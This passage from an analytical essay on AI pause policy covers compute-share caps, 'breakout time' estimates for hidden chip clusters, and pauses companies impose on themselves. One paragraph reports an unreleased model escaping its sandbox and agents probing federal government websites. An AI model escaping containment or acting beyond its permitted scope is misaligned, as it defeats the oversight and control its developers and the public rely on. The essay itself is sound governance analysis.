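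The estimate seems plausible. In Tadepalli's formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% with the same amount of labour reduces the speed of software progress to

(15/64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

or about half. Cutting it to 5% would still leave about a third, so each further cut achieves less.

The effect also wears off as the company buys chips. If its total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, 15% of its capacity will equal 64% of the original capacity after about a year and a half. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem, and *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) recommends one on a company's total research compute as the first of several layers. Companies can accept a percentage cap more easily because it lets them keep growing, but a fixed cap is clearly better for a pause.

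The main difficulty is deciding what counts as improving abilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They exempt some safety work and product development so that companies can use their remaining chips for these. Otherwise, they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They also ignore jobs that use very little compute, which makes sense for accounting but means the limit hardly affects small experiments like those behind many of the training improvements Barnett studied.

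The AI Futures Project's version would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with a few exceptions. This is meant to avoid judging what counts as safety research, since a company that used the published share for other research would give its competitors the benefit for free. The safety requirement would start at about 5%, in case companies found a way to misuse it.

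Setting the customer share at 100% would turn the limit into a pause, because any chip not serving customers would have to stand idle. Any lower share would allow training. If up to 15% of chips could be used for purposes other than serving customers, a company with a million H100s could train on 150,000 of them. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips would do about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as was used to train Grok 4. Auditors can check the share continuously, but a company could build a dangerous model while staying within the limit.

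The overhang is mainly chips. Companies can use each new method as they discover it, so fewer unused methods accumulate than under an ability limit, but they could move their chips back to research within days. The AI Futures Project also notes that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time would be worth more later, when the risk is greater and stronger models could help with safety research.

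### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and stock of enriched uranium to keep its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, at a year or more. This would give other countries time to notice and respond. In a pause on AI, breakout time would be the time a skilled, well-funded team needs to get from permitted models and methods to a dangerous AI.

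Breakout time depends on the number of chips the team can hide, the compute that a dangerous model takes with today's methods, and how quickly the team can improve those methods. If the final training run lasts a year, then

breakout time in years = 1 + ln(K/C) / ln(g)

where K is the compute needed today, C is what the team's chips can do in a year, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. The table assumes that K is 10²⁷ FLOP and that the chips run at 40% utilisation.

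| Hidden H100s | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |

A target of two to three years would leave some room for error if governments need a year to detect and stop a violation. Keeping hidden clusters below 1,000 H100s would provide at least two years even if g were 60, but a limit of 10,000 would be too high unless g were about 3. These results are sensitive to K, which nobody knows. If a dangerous model took only 10²⁶ FLOP, all the times in the g = 10 column would be a year shorter.

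The values of g come from an industry of large companies, and a secret team would probably be slower. But a strong model can help its owner develop the next one, whereas a stock of uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. Every improvement in the permitted models therefore shortens breakout time. Governments could offset this by allowing fewer chips, or by withdrawing the strongest closed models so that a team had to start from weaker ones. The team could still start from the best open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

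Inspectors can't measure breakout time directly. They would have to enforce limits on chips, training and models, and experts would estimate whether those limits still left enough time. If someone leaked a better training method, the estimated time would fall and the limits would have to become stricter. A government that wanted looser limits could dispute the estimate, much as it could dispute any measure of g used to lower a cap.

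This target has the advantage of accounting for overhang. A stock of idle chips or unused methods makes breakout faster, so governments that wanted to keep breakout time constant would have to restrict the stock as well as its use. The target also gives MIRI's limits on chips and research a common purpose, and a way to decide how strict each needs to be.

### Pauses that a company defines for itself

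A company can stop without any of these measures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

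The September pause seems to have been short. The loss chart OpenAI published on November 22 includes an unreleased internal model from that month, according to 机器之心. OpenAI chose when to stop and what would count as enough, and the condition for resuming was its own confidence.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a more deliberate version, in which a leading company would announce that it had stopped all frontier training runs and perhaps small-scale research into new abilities. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits every company. Staff would move to alignment research and products. The company would work with others to make its definition compatible with theirs over time, and would resume training if nobody followed.

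Irving was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigning mainly or only for companies to stop alone. Irving thinks the objection fails against a pause that a company would end if others carried on. But he accepts that a conditional pause isn't simply an easier request. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

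Outsiders can't easily check a pause that a company imposes on itself, and the company can define the pause to leave out whatever it likes. Larsen and Dean point out that audited accounts of how the company used its chips would solve much of the first problem. If the company stopped only its large training runs, its researchers would keep finding methods to use in the next large run. If the researchers stopped too, the overhang would be mostly chips, which the company could return to training as soon as it changed its mind.

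### Which limits could accompany a compute cap

| Limit | When inspectors can check it | How hard it is to evade | Covers better methods | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Before and during training | Hard at declared sites | No | Chips |
| Measured ability | After some training | Moderate, with auditors | Yes | Chips and methods |
| Pre-training loss | During pre-training | Moderate, with auditors | In pre-training only | Chips and pre-training methods |
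| Compute share | Continuously | Depends on the definition | Slows them | Mainly chips |
| Breakout time | Only by estimate | Depends on who estimates it | Yes | Small if the target holds |
| A company's own pause | When the company allows it | Easy | If research stops too | Chips, perhaps methods |

Only the compute cap gives inspectors something to look for outside the data centre, because a large training run needs a lot of chips and power. Checking the other limits requires access to models, records or staff, so they would work best as additional rules at sites that inspectors already visit.

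A perplexity limit would be the easiest to add. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose already lets inspectors request copies of partly trained models, so they could measure each model's perplexity and compare it with that of earlier models trained with the same number of FLOP. An unexpectedly low perplexity would suggest that the developer had used a forbidden method or understated its compute. Inspectors could make this comparison without knowing what level of perplexity is dangerous. They could also test the model's abilities after post-training and halt the project if either measure suggested the model was too capable.

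A cap on each training run doesn't restrict the number of runs, but a limit on total research compute would. If a company with 100,000 H100s could use only 15,000 of them for research, it could do one run of 10²⁴ FLOP every two days instead of three a day. Breakout time could guide all these limits, including the largest cluster that people may keep unmonitored.

Existing models need a rule about use. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In a slowdown, this would keep the newest models out of AI research until people had some experience with them. In a full pause, it would stop working after nine months because every existing model would then be old enough. The group's alternative, a maximum score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for any model that assists with AI research, would work for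 the whole pause. Auditors would have to examine what the strongest models were doing, and they could enforce the rule only where they could see the chips.
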